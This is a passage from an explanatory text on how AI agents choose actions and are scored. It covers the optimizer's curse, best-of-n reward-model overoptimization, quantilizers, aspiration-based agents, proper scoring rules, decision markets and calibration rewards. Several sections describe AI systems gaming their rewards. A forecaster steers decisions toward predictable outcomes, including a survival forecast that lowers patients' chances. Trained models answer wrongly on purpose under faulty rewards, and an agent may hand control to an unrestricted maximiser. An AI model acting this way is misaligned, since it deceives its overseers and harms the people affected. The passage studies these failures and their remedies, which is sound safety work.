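The prior mean is the average value of actions of this kind, and the prior variance measures how much their true values vary. When the prior variance equals the variance of the errors, the adjustment moves each score halfway to the prior mean. Suppose the true values of ten actions and the errors in their scores both vary around 0 with a standard deviation of 1. The top score then averages 2.18, and the true value of the action that gets it averages 1.09, which is half as much.

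If every action has the same prior and the same error variance, the correction moves all the scores toward the prior mean by the same proportion. Their order doesn't change, so the agent makes the same choice with a more realistic forecast. The order can change when some scores are less reliable than others. Suppose the robot's routes have a prior mean of 5 and a prior variance of 4. A well-tested route scores 7 with an error variance of 1, so its corrected score is 5 + 0.8 × 2 = 6.6. A new route scores 8 with an error variance of 12, so its corrected score is 5 + 0.25 × 3 = 5.75. The robot should take the tested route.

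The agent also needs a prior, which it can sometimes estimate from the scores themselves. A reader's comment on the LessWrong forum post *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It* describes ten boxes of gold coins. The label on one box says 50 and is exact. The other nine labels are 53, 52, 37, 60, 44, 36, 56, 45 and 54, and each is off by the difference between two rolls of a 20-sided die. The rolls alone would give the labels a variance of 66.5, and the actual variance is about 71, so nearly all the variation is error. The formula therefore lowers the 60 to about 49, just below the exact box's 50, which is the right order because the other nine boxes each held 45 coins.

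Statisticians are still refining such corrections. *Breaking the Winner's Curse with Bayesian Hybrid Shrinkage* (Mudd et al., 2025) reports that its method gave more accurate estimates than the alternatives and held up in simulations even when some of the method's assumptions failed.

Errors from a biased model are harder to remove than errors from random noise. *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions* (Bastani, Bastani and McLaughlin, 2026) examined 55 papers in *Management Science* that used data to improve decisions. All but two used a predictive model to estimate how much the new decisions would have improved outcomes. A common safeguard is to choose the decisions with one model and evaluate them with another, trained on separate data. This works against random noise but fails when both models share a bias, for example because both are too simple or both pull their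 estimates towards zero where data is scarce.

Bastani and colleagues simulated matching refugees to cities in a setting where no matching could beat random assignment. The standard method still gave an estimated employment gain of about 60%, within the 22–75% range in published work on the real problem. Their preferred check uses only cases where the historical decision happened to match the new one. This avoids modeling what would have happened otherwise, but it requires historical decisions that involved some chance, and its estimates can be very noisy.

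### Rare, enormous errors

Normally distributed errors are rarely very large. Errors with *heavy tails* take extreme values much more often. The table compares two agents whose actions have true values with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. One agent's scores have normally distributed errors, also with a standard deviation of 1. The other agent's scores are exact, except that one in a thousand is too high by a random amount between 100 and 1,000.

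| Candidates | True value of the top scorer, normal errors | True value of the top scorer, rare huge errors |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.09 | 1.52 |
| 100 | 1.77 | 2.27 |
| 1,000 | 2.29 | 1.19 |
| 10,000 | 2.72 | about 0 |

Scoring more candidates keeps helping when the errors are normally distributed, but if a few errors are huge, it helps only until the search is wide enough to find one. After that, the agent is effectively choosing at random. Moving every score halfway back to the mean wouldn't fix this, because a score of 500 would become 250 and still be the highest. An agent that accounted for this pattern of errors would treat a score of 500 as a sign of an error and ignore it.

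*Catastrophic Goodhart* (2024) proves a general version of the contrast. Suppose the errors are independent of the true values, which have no upper limit. If very large errors are rare enough, demanding ever higher scores raises the expected true value without limit, but it may not if the errors are heavy-tailed. The usual safeguard in training language models, a penalty on *KL divergence* (a measure of how far one probability distribution has moved from another), doesn't solve the problem. A policy can take a hugely overrated action often enough to raise its average score a great deal, but rarely enough that it hardly differs from the original policy.

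### Best-of-n selection

Researchers can measure these effects directly in language models. In *best-of-n* selection, a language model writes n answers, a reward model scores them, and the system returns the one with the highest score. A reward model is trained on comparisons between answers to predict which ones people prefer.

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, avoided the cost of human judgements by letting one large reward model play the part of the people. Its scores counted as the truth, and its choices between pairs of answers trained smaller reward models, the proxies. They then selected answers with a proxy and looked at the true score:

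true score = d(α − βd), where d = √KL and KL = log n − (n − 1)/n

KL measures how far selection has moved the answers from what the model usually writes, and log is the natural logarithm. The constant α reflects how much selection helps at first, and β reflects how quickly errors offset that benefit. With α = 1 and β = 0.25, for example, the true score would peak at 1.0 when n is about 147 and fall to 0.66 by n = 60,000. Gao and colleagues chose the formula using data up to n = 1,000, and its prediction held when they tested it at n = 60,000.

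Larger proxies and more training data both raised the true score. Proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons did little better than chance. Gao and colleagues also note that independent normal errors can't explain their curves, because with such errors the true score would rise whenever the proxy score rose.

These experiments used models of the GPT-3 generation and left open how the safe amount of selection depends on the amount of data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, answer this with a bound on the gain over the original policy:

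gain ≤ σ√(2 × min{K, log(1 + 2pM)})

K is the allowed KL divergence, M is the number of comparisons in the training data, σ is the spread of true quality among answers, and p is the chance that an answer is relevant to a prompt. The data term comes from the limited number of answers the comparisons cover. M comparisons involve at most 2M answers, of which about 2pM are relevant to a particular prompt, and the data contain no information about any others. The agent can't do better than pick the best of those 2pM, and the best of n normal draws, when n is large, exceeds the average by roughly σ√(2 log n).

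Selection should therefore stop when K is about log(pM). For best-of-n, this means the useful n grows roughly in proportion to the number of comparisons. But more comparisons bring sharply diminishing returns. If we ignore p, increasing the number from 1,000 to 300,000 raises the achievable gain by only about 35%.

Aouad and colleagues tested the formula by treating the scores of a 70-billion-parameter reward model as the truth, with proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters and up to 300,000 comparisons. The formula explained 97–99% of the variation in performance, including when they added noise to the comparisons. The bound levels off rather than falling when the data run out, because it describes the best gain the data could support. A real proxy can do worse, as in the curves of Gao and colleagues, which turn downward.

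### Penalising uncertain scores

An agent can also lower a score when it has reason to doubt it:

cautious score = score − λ × uncertainty

The constant λ sets the strength of the penalty. The penalty only lowers scores, whereas the Bayesian correction raises those that fall below the prior mean. It also has the opposite effect to the search rule in "Predicting what each action will lead to", which gives a bonus to candidates the search has rarely tried. An agent can use both rules, favouring uncertain actions while searching and penalising them when it chooses what to carry out, because trying an unfamiliar candidate in a simulator risks little but carrying it out may risk more.

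The hard part is measuring the uncertainty. In *From Curiosity to Caution*, Yu, Wu and Block (2026) trained a small network on ordinary answers to predict the reward model's internal representation of each answer. The network predicts well for familiar kinds of answer and badly for unfamiliar ones, so its error serves as the measure of uncertainty. They used a 3-billion-parameter Llama model and up to n = 512 answers per question. Each cell in the table shows the best accuracy at any n, followed by the accuracy at n = 512.

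| Questions | Reward model alone | Reward model with penalty | Penalty alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 79.3% → 71.5% | 82.6% → 81.1% | 81.3% → 80.3% |
| MATH-500 (harder mathematics) | 11.5% → 8.5% | 12.3% → 10.1% | 13.6% → 11.9% |
| BIG-Bench Hard (mixed reasoning) | 17.3% → 1.7% | 18.5% → 11.0% | 22.9% → 22.1% |

On the school problems, the penalty removed most of the damage from heavy selection. On one question, the reward model ranked a long, wrong answer first out of 1,000, and the penalty moved it to 996th. On another, the penalty moved a short, correct answer from 976th to first.

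Yu and colleagues trained the small network only on school problems, but the penalty also helped on the other two sets. On those sets, though, picking the most familiar-looking answer and ignoring the reward model worked better than combining familiarity with the model's score, since a penalty can limit the damage from a bad score but can't make the score informative.

The design of the uncertainty measure mattered too. When the small network predicted the outputs of a random network instead, accuracy at n = 512 never exceeded 74.9% on the school problems. Networks that predicted the reward model's representations more closely also did slightly worse, probably because they predicted the representations of strange answers well too. The tests used one small language model, and the proof that the method beats plain best-of-n covers only a simplified linear case. A penalty on unfamiliar answers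 will also reject some answers that are unfamiliar because they are unusually good.

### Not taking the highest score

Other designs keep the scores as they are and change how the agent chooses. Suppose the delivery robot can copy any of 10,000 trips that human couriers have made, all equally common. On one of those trips, the courier cut through an operating theatre. The robot's evaluation function doesn't account for operating theatres and gives that trip a score of 100, while the other scores are spread evenly from 0 to 10.

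| Rule | Chance of going through the operating theatre |
|---|---|
| Highest score | Certain |
| Random, with chances proportional to e^score | Almost certain |
| Any trip scoring at least 9, picked evenly | About 1 in 1,000 |
| Quantilizer: a random trip from the top 1% | 1 in 100 |
| Highest score after an uncertainty penalty | None if the penalty is more than about 90, otherwise certain |
| Aspiration: an average score of 9 | From 0 to 9%, depending on how the robot reaches the average |

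Random choice weighted by score, often called *softmax*, spreads the robot's choices among trips with similar scores. It gives almost no protection against a large error, because each trip's weight is the exponential of its score, and e¹⁰⁰ is far larger than all the other weights combined.

*Satisficing*, a term from the economist Herbert Simon, means accepting any option that is good enough. The low figure in the table depends on the robot being equally likely to choose any trip that passes. A satisficer could instead take the first acceptable trip it finds. If it checks the most promising trips first, it will go through the operating theatre every time.

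### Quantilizers

Jessica Taylor proposed a more precise version of satisficing, called a *quantilizer*, in 2015 while at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). A quantilizer starts from a *base distribution*, which is the probability that a trusted source, such as a human courier, would take each action. It ranks the actions by score, keeps the highest-scoring ones that together make up a share q of the distribution, and picks one of these at random, in proportion to their base probabilities.

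Keeping only a share q of the distribution multiplies the chance of each surviving action by at most 1/q. If D(a) is the base distribution's chance of taking action a, and Q(a) is the quantilizer's, then

Q(a) ≤ D(a)/q

Now suppose each action has a hidden cost c(a), which the scores leave out and which is never negative. Multiplying both sides by c(a) and adding up over all actions gives

Σ Q(a)c(a) ≤ (1/q) × Σ D(a)c(a)

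The quantilizer's expected hidden harm is therefore at most 1/q times that of the base distribution. If couriers cause some harm once in 10,000 trips, a quantilizer with q = 1% causes it at most once in 100. The rate reaches that limit when every harmful action ranks in the top 1%, as the operating-theatre trip does.

A smaller q raises the average score but weakens the guarantee. If scores under the base distribution are normal, the top 10% average 1.75 standard deviations above the mean, and the top 1% average 2.67. Moving from 10% to 1% raises the average score by less than one standard deviation but makes the permitted harm ten times larger.

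Taylor also proved that no other rule offers a better guarantee when nothing is known about which actions carry hidden harm. Any rule that makes some action more than 1/q times as likely as in the base distribution does worse if that action carries all the harm. Carey (2019), in *How useful is quantilization for mitigating specification-gaming?*, points out that this also applies to agents that maximise a weighted sum of their score and their similarity to human behaviour. Such an agent can still settle on a single action, with no limit on the resulting harm.

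Best-of-n selection gives a similar guarantee, as a comment on *Explained simply quantilizers* notes. The system can only return an answer it has drawn, and the chance that a given answer appears among n draws is at most n times its chance of appearing in a single draw. Picking the best of 100 therefore multiplies the expected hidden harm by at most 100, the same limit as for a 1% quantilizer.

The guarantee depends on the base distribution having a low expected cost, and the designer has to know or trust that it does. The agent must also be able to reproduce that distribution, because an imperfect imitation of human couriers may do things that no courier would.

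The bound also requires that the hidden part contain only costs. If couriers occasionally stop to report a fire, the score records only a slow trip, so the quantilizer drops this behavior, and the bound doesn't cover the lost benefit. Carey proves that if hidden effects can be good or bad without limit, only plain imitation of the base distribution has any guarantee. *When to use quantilization* argues that this is the situation in fully general tasks, where actions have long chains of consequences. For more limited tasks, it argues that quantilizing may make sense if being modestly better than a human is enough and the human has put everything important into the score or the demonstrations.

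Repeated choices also weaken the bound on harm. An agent that quantilizes each of ten steps separately with q = 10% can make a particular ten-step sequence 10¹⁰ times as likely as it was under the base distribution, so the bound is useless if the harm requires all ten steps. *Quantilal control for finite MDPs* extends the method to many steps and gives an efficient algorithm, but assumes that the costs are independent.

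Carey tested quantilizers on three simple games in which the score was a poor proxy for good play. In one, the agent had to make a simulated leg hop forward, but the score measured how far the leg leaned. The quantilizers beat agents trained to maximise the score in all three games. But only the quantilizer with q = 1% did substantially better than plain imitation of the human players, and only in the hopping game. In the other two games, the quantilizers did somewhat worse than imitation. One of these was a pinball game, the only one of the three in which the theoretical guarantee applied.

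### Aiming for a range

A satisficer accepts any amount at or above a minimum, including the largest possible amount. An *aspiration-based* agent can also have an upper limit. *Non-maximizing policies that fulfill multi-criterion aspirations in expectation* (Dima, Fischer and colleagues, 2024) describes an agent that tracks several quantities at once and tries to keep their expected totals inside a chosen set. For example, a shopping agent might have to buy ten pieces of fruit, in any mix of apples and oranges, for at most €1 each. The agent never combines the quantities into one score, because the set already defines which trade-offs are acceptable.

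The lift tree shows how this works with a single quantity. Taking the stairs gives exactly 8. Taking the lift can give an expected total anywhere from 7.6, if the robot would wait at a broken lift, to 8.5, if it would turn back. Suppose the robot's aspiration is 8.2.

1. The robot picks an action that can meet the aspiration. The lift can, because 8.2 lies between 7.6 and 8.5.
2. It works out what to aim for in each state that might follow. A working lift gives 10, so the aspiration at a broken lift must be 4, since 0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × 4 = 8.2.
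3. If the lift is broken, the robot turns back with probability ⅔ and waits with probability ⅓, which gives ⅔ × 5 + ⅓ × 2 = 4.

When there are several quantities, the agent uses regions instead of intervals. It first works backward to find which combinations of expected totals it can still reach from each state. To keep this manageable, it approximates each region with a simple shape whose corners come from a few reference policies. For two quantities, the shape is a triangle.

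At each step, the agent shifts the aspiration set, and shrinks it if necessary, until it fits inside what a candidate action can reach. It does this for several candidates that move the totals in different directions, then picks one at random, with probabilities that keep the average inside the original set. After seeing the resulting state, it adjusts the set again. Dima and colleagues prove that the expected totals end up inside the original set if the world model is correct and finite, the agent never returns to an earlier state, and the aspiration was initially achievable.

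An aspiration-based agent needs accurate estimates of its actions' values, while a maximising agent only needs estimates that rank the actions correctly. For example, if the lift actually works 40% of the time, the robot that aims for 8.2 gets an average of 6.4.

The guarantee also covers only averages. Take the three routes from the last section, where A scores (10, 0) for speed and safety, B scores (4, 4) and C scores (0, 10). Suppose the robot must average at least 3 for speed and 5 for safety. It can do this by taking A, through the crowded lobby, on 40% of its trips and C on the rest. It can also avoid the lobby entirely by taking B on 80% of its trips and C on the rest. Dima and colleagues want agents to choose among such options with safety in mind. An agent could prefer actions that make the totals less variable, that resemble a default policy, or that keep it out of positions where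 a malfunction could cause chaos. They advise against maximising any of these criteria, because that could bring back the original problem.

A harmful action can also have ordinary totals. If nobody measures damage to the floors, an agent can meet its aspiration exactly and still ruin them. The agent might also build a helper that lacks its limits, which is the same objection raised against target ranges. This objection is even stronger against a satisficer, because building a maximiser is a very effective way to reach a threshold.

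Quantilizers partly address the risk of an agent handing control to a maximiser, according to MIRI's *New paper* (2015), which announced Taylor's work. The trusted source would very rarely hand over control this way, so a quantilizer would rarely do it either. If couriers let an untested program take over on one trip in a million, a 1% quantilizer based on their behaviour would do so on at most one in 10,000. That may still be too often if a handover can't be undone.

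## Rewarding predictions so that they stay honest

Forward evaluation depends on forecasts, such as the 0.7 chance that the lift works. "Predicting what each action will lead to" covered world models that get such numbers wrong. But even with the right number, a forecaster, whether a person or a program, may receive a higher reward for reporting a different one.

Suppose a building manager pays a forecaster 1 minus the size of the error. If the lift works with probability 0.7 and the forecaster reports r, the expected payment is 0.7r + 0.3(1 − r). An honest report of 0.7 earns 0.58 on average, but a report of 1 earns 0.70, so the forecaster earns more by exaggerating.

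### Proper scoring rules

Under a proper scoring rule, no report has a higher expected score than the honest one. The rule is *strictly proper* if every other report has a lower expected score. Two rules of this kind are in wide use:

- The quadratic rule charges a penalty of (o − r)², where o is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. The average penalty over many forecasts is the *Brier score*, after Glenn Brier, who proposed it in 1950.
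- The logarithmic rule gives a score of ln(q), where q is the probability the forecaster gave to what actually happened.

The proof for the quadratic rule takes two lines. If the true probability is p, then

expected penalty = p(1 − r)² + (1 − p)r²
= (r − p)² + p(1 − p)

The first term is zero only when r = p, and the report has no effect on the second.

The quadratic and logarithmic rules differ most in how they score confident mistakes. If a forecaster reports 0.99 for an event that doesn't happen, the quadratic penalty is 0.98, close to the maximum of 1. The logarithmic score is −4.6, and it would be minus infinity for a report of 1.

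*Information Elicitation for Decision Making* (Chen and Kash, 2011) gives a general recipe for proper scoring rules. It starts with a curve showing what an honest forecaster earns on average for each probability p of the event. The curve must be convex, meaning that it bends upward or is straight. A report of r earns the height of the curve's tangent at r, measured at p = 1 if the event happens and at p = 0 if it doesn't. A tangent to a convex curve never rises above it, so no report earns more on average than an honest one.

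If the reward is 1 minus the squared error, an honest forecaster's expected reward is 1 − p(1 − p), where p is the event's probability. This is 1 when p is 0 or 1, and falls to 0.75 when p is 0.5. An honest forecaster therefore gets the highest expected reward from events that are nearly certain to happen or nearly certain not to. This does no harm as long as the forecaster can't influence which events are scored or how they turn out.

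### When the forecast decides the action

Suppose the manager must choose between action A, which succeeds with probability 0.5, and action B, which succeeds with probability 0.1. The manager asks a forecaster for both probabilities, takes the action with the higher forecast, and pays the forecaster 1 minus the squared error of the forecast for that action.

If the forecaster is honest, the manager takes A, and the forecaster earns 1 − 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.75 on average. If the forecaster reports A as 0.05 and B as 0.1, the manager takes B, and the forecaster earns 1 − 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.91 on average. The lie goes undiscovered because nobody tries A. The logarithmic rule has the same fault, with an average score of −0.33 for B and −0.69 for A.

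In 2010, Abraham Othman and Tuomas Sandholm showed that if the manager's choice involves no chance, no scoring rule can be strictly proper, because misreporting an action that the manager will not take doesn't lower the forecaster's score. They also showed that a rule treating all outcomes alike can't even guarantee that the manager picks the best action. The table shows what the forecaster earns on average under their remedy and two later ones.

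| How the manager pays | Truth | A reported as 0.05 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 minus the squared error | 0.75 | 0.91 |
| The squared error as a penalty, plus 1 if the action succeeds | 0.25 | 0.01 |
| 1 minus the squared error, divided by the chance of the action taken (99% for the favourite, 1% for the other) | 1.66 | 1.46 |
| 1 minus the squared error, minus an honest rival's score | 0 | −0.20 |

### Paying for success as well as accuracy

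Othman and Sandholm's remedy, in the second row, pays 2r − r² after a success and −r² after a failure. An honest forecaster earns p² on average, so the forecaster wants the manager to take the action most likely to succeed. Exaggerating also reduces the forecaster's average earnings. If the forecaster reports B as 0.6, the manager takes B and the forecaster loses 0.24 on average. The forecast for the rejected action may still be false, since any figure below the chosen action's forecast earns the same.

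Oesterheld and Conitzer, in *Decision Scoring Rules*, worked out what is possible when there are more than two outcomes. In their setting, an expert recommends an action and forecasts its results, and the manager follows the recommendation and then pays. If the manager has no private information, the proper rules are, apart from some edge cases, those of the form

payment = f(m) × (u − m) + F(m)

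Here m is the expected utility that the expert reports for the recommended action, and u is the utility of the outcome that follows. F is a convex function whose slope, f, must never be negative. If F(m) = m², the reward is 2mu − m². When success is worth 1 and failure 0, this is Othman and Sandholm's rule again.

Oesterheld and Conitzer interpret such a rule as selling the expert shares in the project. Each share pays out u and costs more than the last. With F(m) = m², the price of the next share is half the number already bought. An expert who expects a utility of 0.5 therefore stops at one share, which costs 0.25 in total and pays 0.5 on average. The number of shares reveals the expert's forecast, and owning them gives the expert a reason to recommend the best action.

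The manager can learn very little this way, because a proper rule can strictly reward an honest recommendation and an honest report of its expected utility, but nothing else about the outcome. If the manager has private information, the rule can also reward forecasts of that. In the lift tree, an expert can earn more by correctly reporting that the lift's expected utility is 8.5. But different forecasts give that same average. One is a 70% chance of 10 and a 30% chance of 5, and another is a 76% chance of 10, a 14% chance of 5 and a 10% chance of 2. No proper rule can penalise an expert who reports the second forecast when the first is true, although only the second includes a long wait.

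Any reward for such details would favour predictable actions. Suppose the best action can lead to any of ten equally likely outcomes, while a bad action always leads to the same bad outcome. A version of the quadratic rule for many outcomes gives an honest expert an average reward of 0.1 for the best action and a reward of 1 for the bad one.

The manager also has to give the outcome a numerical score for how good it was. Hudson (2024), in *Joint Scoring Rules*, objects that this is often difficult and that the method can fail if the outcome changes the manager's values or ability to report them honestly.

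When there are several experts, the manager must make sure none of them profits from the project's failure, so the manager can't let them bet against it. The manager also generally can't pay experts according to how much they changed the decision. There are exceptions. For example, if one expert sometimes knows the best action for certain, the manager can follow that expert and pay a second one purely for accuracy, because the second can't affect the choice.

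### Giving every action a chance

Robin Hanson proposed *decision markets* to pool many people's forecasts. The manager opens one market for each action. Traders take turns revising the market's forecast, and each earns the amount by which their revision improves its score. After the manager acts, the markets for the other actions are void.

Chen, Kash and colleagues, in *Decision Markets With Good Incentives*, give the example of a manager hiring one of two software developers. The markets give developer A a 60% chance of finishing on time and developer B an 80% chance. A trader believes the true figures are 70% and 80%, so only A's forecast needs correcting, but correcting it pays only if the manager hires A. The trader can get A hired by pushing B's forecast below 70%.

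Paying for success doesn't solve this, as another example from Othman and Sandholm shows. Two actions succeed with probabilities 0.8 and 0.75, but the market forecasts are 0.8 and 0.3. An honest trader earns nothing, because the manager takes the first action, whose forecast was already right. If the trader instead reports 0.81 for the second action, the manager takes that one, and the trader gains 0.45² − 0.06², or about 0.20, for moving its forecast closer to 0.75.

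The solution is to give every action some chance of being taken and divide the score by the probability of the action taken. In the third row of the table, the manager takes the favourite 99% of the time and the other action 1% of the time. The forecast for the less likely action is scored only one time in a hundred, but its score is then multiplied by a hundred. The forecaster's average score is therefore the sum of the scores for both actions, whichever one the manager favours, and lying about A lowers it by about 0.20.

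Chen and Kash proved that giving every action a chance of being chosen is enough to make strict honesty possible with a single forecaster, but left open whether it is always necessary. Chen and colleagues proved that it is both necessary and sufficient for making strict honesty possible in decision markets. Achieving that honesty also requires the right payments. Chen and Kash describe a market that chooses between two actions at random, in proportion to their forecasts, but doesn't adjust the scores correctly. If the forecasts are 0.8 and 0.7 and both are right, the next trader does best by changing both to 0.75, so the manager can't tell from the forecasts which action is better.

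This method requires the manager to take bad actions occasionally. Making them rarer increases the manager's worst possible loss without limit, because the score for an action with a one-in-a-million chance is multiplied by a million. *Implementing Securities Based Decision Markets with Stochastic Decision Rules* (Wang, 2020) describes insurance that moves this risk to a third party but doesn't remove it. Hudson adds that people often can't commit to taking a terrible action at random, and that training a model on very rare actions requires enormous amounts of data.

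### Setting forecasters against each other

Hudson's own remedy is to have at least two forecasters report on every action. Each forecaster's reward is its own score minus the average score of the others. For each action, the manager believes the most favourable forecast, then takes the action that looks best. This method needs neither a utility score nor a random choice.

If two forecasters both report A as 0.05, the manager takes B and each forecaster earns 0.91 − 0.91 = 0, so they gain nothing by steering the manager to the predictable action. If either one honestly reported A as 0.5 instead, the manager would take A, and that forecaster would earn about 0.20 while the other lost the same amount.

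An equilibrium is a set of reports in which no forecaster can do better by changing only its own. Hudson proves that in every equilibrium, the manager takes the best action and all the forecasts for that action are honest. Among rules that give no outcome, action or forecaster special treatment, only zero-sum rules like this one can achieve that. Forecasts for rejected actions may still be somewhat wrong. If the manager wants honest forecasts for those too, it only needs to randomise among acceptable actions and can give terrible ones zero probability.

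The proofs assume that every forecaster knows the true probabilities. If forecasts contain independent errors, believing the most favourable one brings back the optimizer's curse. Averaging the forecasts would reduce that bias, and Hudson's result still holds when the forecasts of two forecasters are averaged. With three or more, all of them could understate how good the best action is, and no single forecaster could correct the average.

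Hudson tested the idea in a toy environment with eight actions and eight outcomes, where training could reward a model for influencing the choice of action. Models trained without competition became more accurate about the actions taken, but their accuracy over all actions fell sharply after an early rise, and the user's utility stopped improving. With zero-sum training, both kinds of accuracy and the user's utility rose. Zero-sum training also removed manipulation that a model had already learned. Competition between two differing predictions from the same model removed it faster and more thoroughly than eliminating the reward for influence did.

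### Forecasts that change what they predict

A forecast can also affect the event it predicts. A forecast of inflation changes what people buy, and a forecast of crime changes where the police patrol. Researchers call this *performative prediction*.

Suppose a program forecasts whether patients will survive, and doctors treat patients more intensively when the forecast is better. If the program reports r, a patient's real chance of survival is 0.2 + 0.5r, so only a forecast of 0.4 turns out to be right. If the program's score is 1 minus the squared error, that forecast scores 0.76 on average, while a forecast of 0 scores 0.80. The forecast of 0 is wrong, because the patient still has a 20% chance of survival. It scores higher because the outcome is easier to predict at 20% than at 40%, which more than makes up for the error. A program that maximised its score would therefore report 0, reducing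 the patient's chance of survival from 40% to 20%.

The cause is that the curve of expected scores is lowest in the middle, where the outcome is most uncertain. Hudson, drawing on earlier work by Oesterheld and colleagues, describes two risks. Forecasters gain by making the world more predictable, and the forecasts that score best are usually ones they would no longer believe after making them. As an extreme case of the first risk, Hudson notes that a dead person is much more predictable than a living one.

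Training on past records doesn't directly reward such influence, because a new forecast can't change an old outcome. Hudson lists several ways it could still arise. A model might search for the forecast with the highest expected score, or carry a habit learned from old data into a setting where its forecasts affect outcomes. Competition between models could also favour those whose forecasts come true because people act on them. The evidence so far is theoretical, apart from toy experiments like Hudson's.

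One remedy is to ask for a separate forecast for each possible response, such as "if the doctors treat intensively". The forecast can't change the outcome by changing the response, because the response is part of the question. But somebody still has to choose a response, which brings back the problem of actions A and B and requires one of the remedies above. The options also have to be detailed enough that the forecast can't influence what they leave open. In Hudson's example, a professor asks for forecasts about nearby restaurants without specifying a dish. A forecast that lunch will be disappointing could make the professor order something cheap, which makes the forecast come true. More detail means more options, but Hudson shows that the professor can repeatedly split them in half, so a thousand options need only about ten comparisons.

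### Answering and abstaining

A language model that answers a question implicitly predicts that the answer is right. Most tests give 1 point for a right answer and 0 for a wrong answer or "I don't know". An answer with probability p of being right then earns p points on average, so guessing scores better than abstaining whenever p is above zero. Even a random guess at someone's birthday earns about 1/365 of a point on average.

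If a wrong answer instead costs t/(1 − t) points, the expected score is

p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t)

This is positive only when p is greater than t. A model that should answer only when it is more than 50% confident needs a penalty of 1 point. For 75% the penalty is 3, and for 90% it is 9.

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, argue that ordinary grading is a major reason why models state falsehoods confidently. Some errors come from the first stage of training, when a model learns to predict text. If 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear exactly once, they expect the model to get at least 20% of birthdays wrong, because there is no pattern to learn. Later training could teach it to say "I don't know", but developers choose and tune models using tests that penalize this answer. Nine of ten popular tests graded answers only as right or wrong, with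 no credit for abstaining, and the tenth gave partial credit for it. OpenAI's article of the same title says such falsehoods are not inevitable, because models can abstain when uncertain.

Kalai and colleagues propose stating the penalty for a wrong answer in the question, so that the model can tell when to guess. *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026) tested this on 4,326 factual questions with Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5, all released in 2025. With penalties of 3 and 9, all four models scored below zero, which is worse than if they had never answered.

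They also tested a simple safeguard, in which a model answers twice and abstains if the answers disagree. Under ordinary grading, this reduced errors but also lowered accuracy, so a developer who wanted a high test score would reject it. When the questions stated the penalty, the safeguard improved the score of every model at every penalty. At a penalty of zero, the model picked the better of its two answers instead of abstaining. They didn't test whether changing the grading would lead developers to build more reliable models.

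### Training models to state their confidence

Training can reward guessing in the same way, as *Reaching Beyond the Mode* (2026) points out, if the reward depends only on whether the answer is right. An alternative is to have the model state its confidence c as well. *RLCR*, a method from Damani and colleagues at MIT, uses the reward

correctness − (c − correctness)²

where correctness is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. The reward is 2c − c² for a right answer and −c² for a wrong one, which is the formula Othman and Sandholm used to keep a forecaster honest about actions. The model chooses its answer much as the manager's forecaster influences the choice of action, so it has the same temptation to pick something predictable. A deliberately wrong answer with a stated confidence of 0 is a perfect forecast.

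The RLCR reward is also closely related to penalties for wrong answers. Suppose an examiner picks the threshold t at random with weight 2(1 − t), which favours low values, and the model answers only if its stated confidence c is above t. The model's average score is then exactly the RLCR reward. Stating a confidence of 0.6 therefore amounts to answering at every threshold below 0.6 and abstaining at every threshold above it.

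Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration*, worked out which rewards of this kind remove the incentive to answer wrongly on purpose. The reward must be proper for the stated confidence, and when that confidence is near 0, a right answer must earn at least as much as a wrong one. RLCR just meets this second condition, because both answers earn 0. If the squared error counts double, the right answer earns −1 and the wrong one still earns 0, so a model does better by answering wrongly on purpose whenever its chance of being right is below one half.

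They trained the 3-billion-parameter version of Qwen 2.5 on questions about sets of documents, after removing two documents at random from each set. The table shows the percentage of correct answers.

| Reward | Easy | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness only | 62.7 | 42.5 | 21.0 |
| Correctness minus squared error (RLCR) | 63.2 | 41.8 | 20.3 |
| Correctness minus twice the squared error | 53.0 | 23.2 | 9.6 |
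| Correctness plus logarithmic score | 20.2 | 6.2 | 2.0 |
| Squared error only, as a penalty | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |

As the theory predicts, the faulty rewards did the most damage on hard questions, where an honest attempt is least likely to succeed. Some models trained with faulty rewards answered "Unknown" with a confidence of 0. The damage was hard to predict from one subject to another. Doubling the squared error barely changed accuracy on one set of mathematics problems but reduced it to almost zero on another. Tan and colleagues leave the reason open.

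*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) instead attributes RLCR's safety to the squared error having a maximum, whereas the logarithmic penalty can grow without limit. Tan and colleagues' results show that this can't be the whole reason, because the doubled squared error still has a maximum. They also describe a reward with an unlimited penalty that passes their test. The reward is c for a right answer and c + ln(1 − c) for a wrong one. Training with it mostly kept accuracy close to that of correctness-only training. The exception was one set of mathematics problems, where accuracy on the easy questions was 33% instead of 53%, so passing the test doesn't guarantee that training will go well.

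Training on correctness alone left the models the most overconfident, while RLCR's reward produced well-calibrated confidence on the mathematics problems for which Tan and colleagues plotted calibration. They tested only small models, with at most about 4 billion parameters. *RL-ARC* (October 2026) builds on the same reward but also uses the confidence the model expresses in its reasoning.

All these rewards need a grader that can tell whether an answer is right. Tan and colleagues warn that a grader's mistakes can distort the confidence models learn to report. If a grader accepts 10% of wrong answers, a model that is right 60% of the time gets the most reward by stating 64% confidence, the chance that the grader accepts its answer. The problem is greater when people must grade an action before they know its outcome, as discussed in "Judging an action after its outcome is known".

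## Judging an action after its outcome is known

A grader who waits to see how an action turns out doesn't have to predict the result, but one result is weak evidence about any single action. Suppose the delivery robot makes thirty small decisions on a trip and arrives late. It gets one low score for the whole trip, whether the delay came from the lift, a wrong turn upstairs or an unavoidable crowd. Pignatelli and colleagues point out that as tasks get more complicated, each action affects less of the outcome.

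Luck makes this worse. For a robot that turns back when the lift is broken, pressing the button is the right choice, with an average score of 8.5 against 8. But if the robot judged that choice only by the latest trip, it would count the choice as a mistake 30% of the time. Averaging over many trips solves this, but scores for lift trips have a standard deviation of about 2.3, so the robot needs about 84 lift trips before the half-point lead is twice the standard error.

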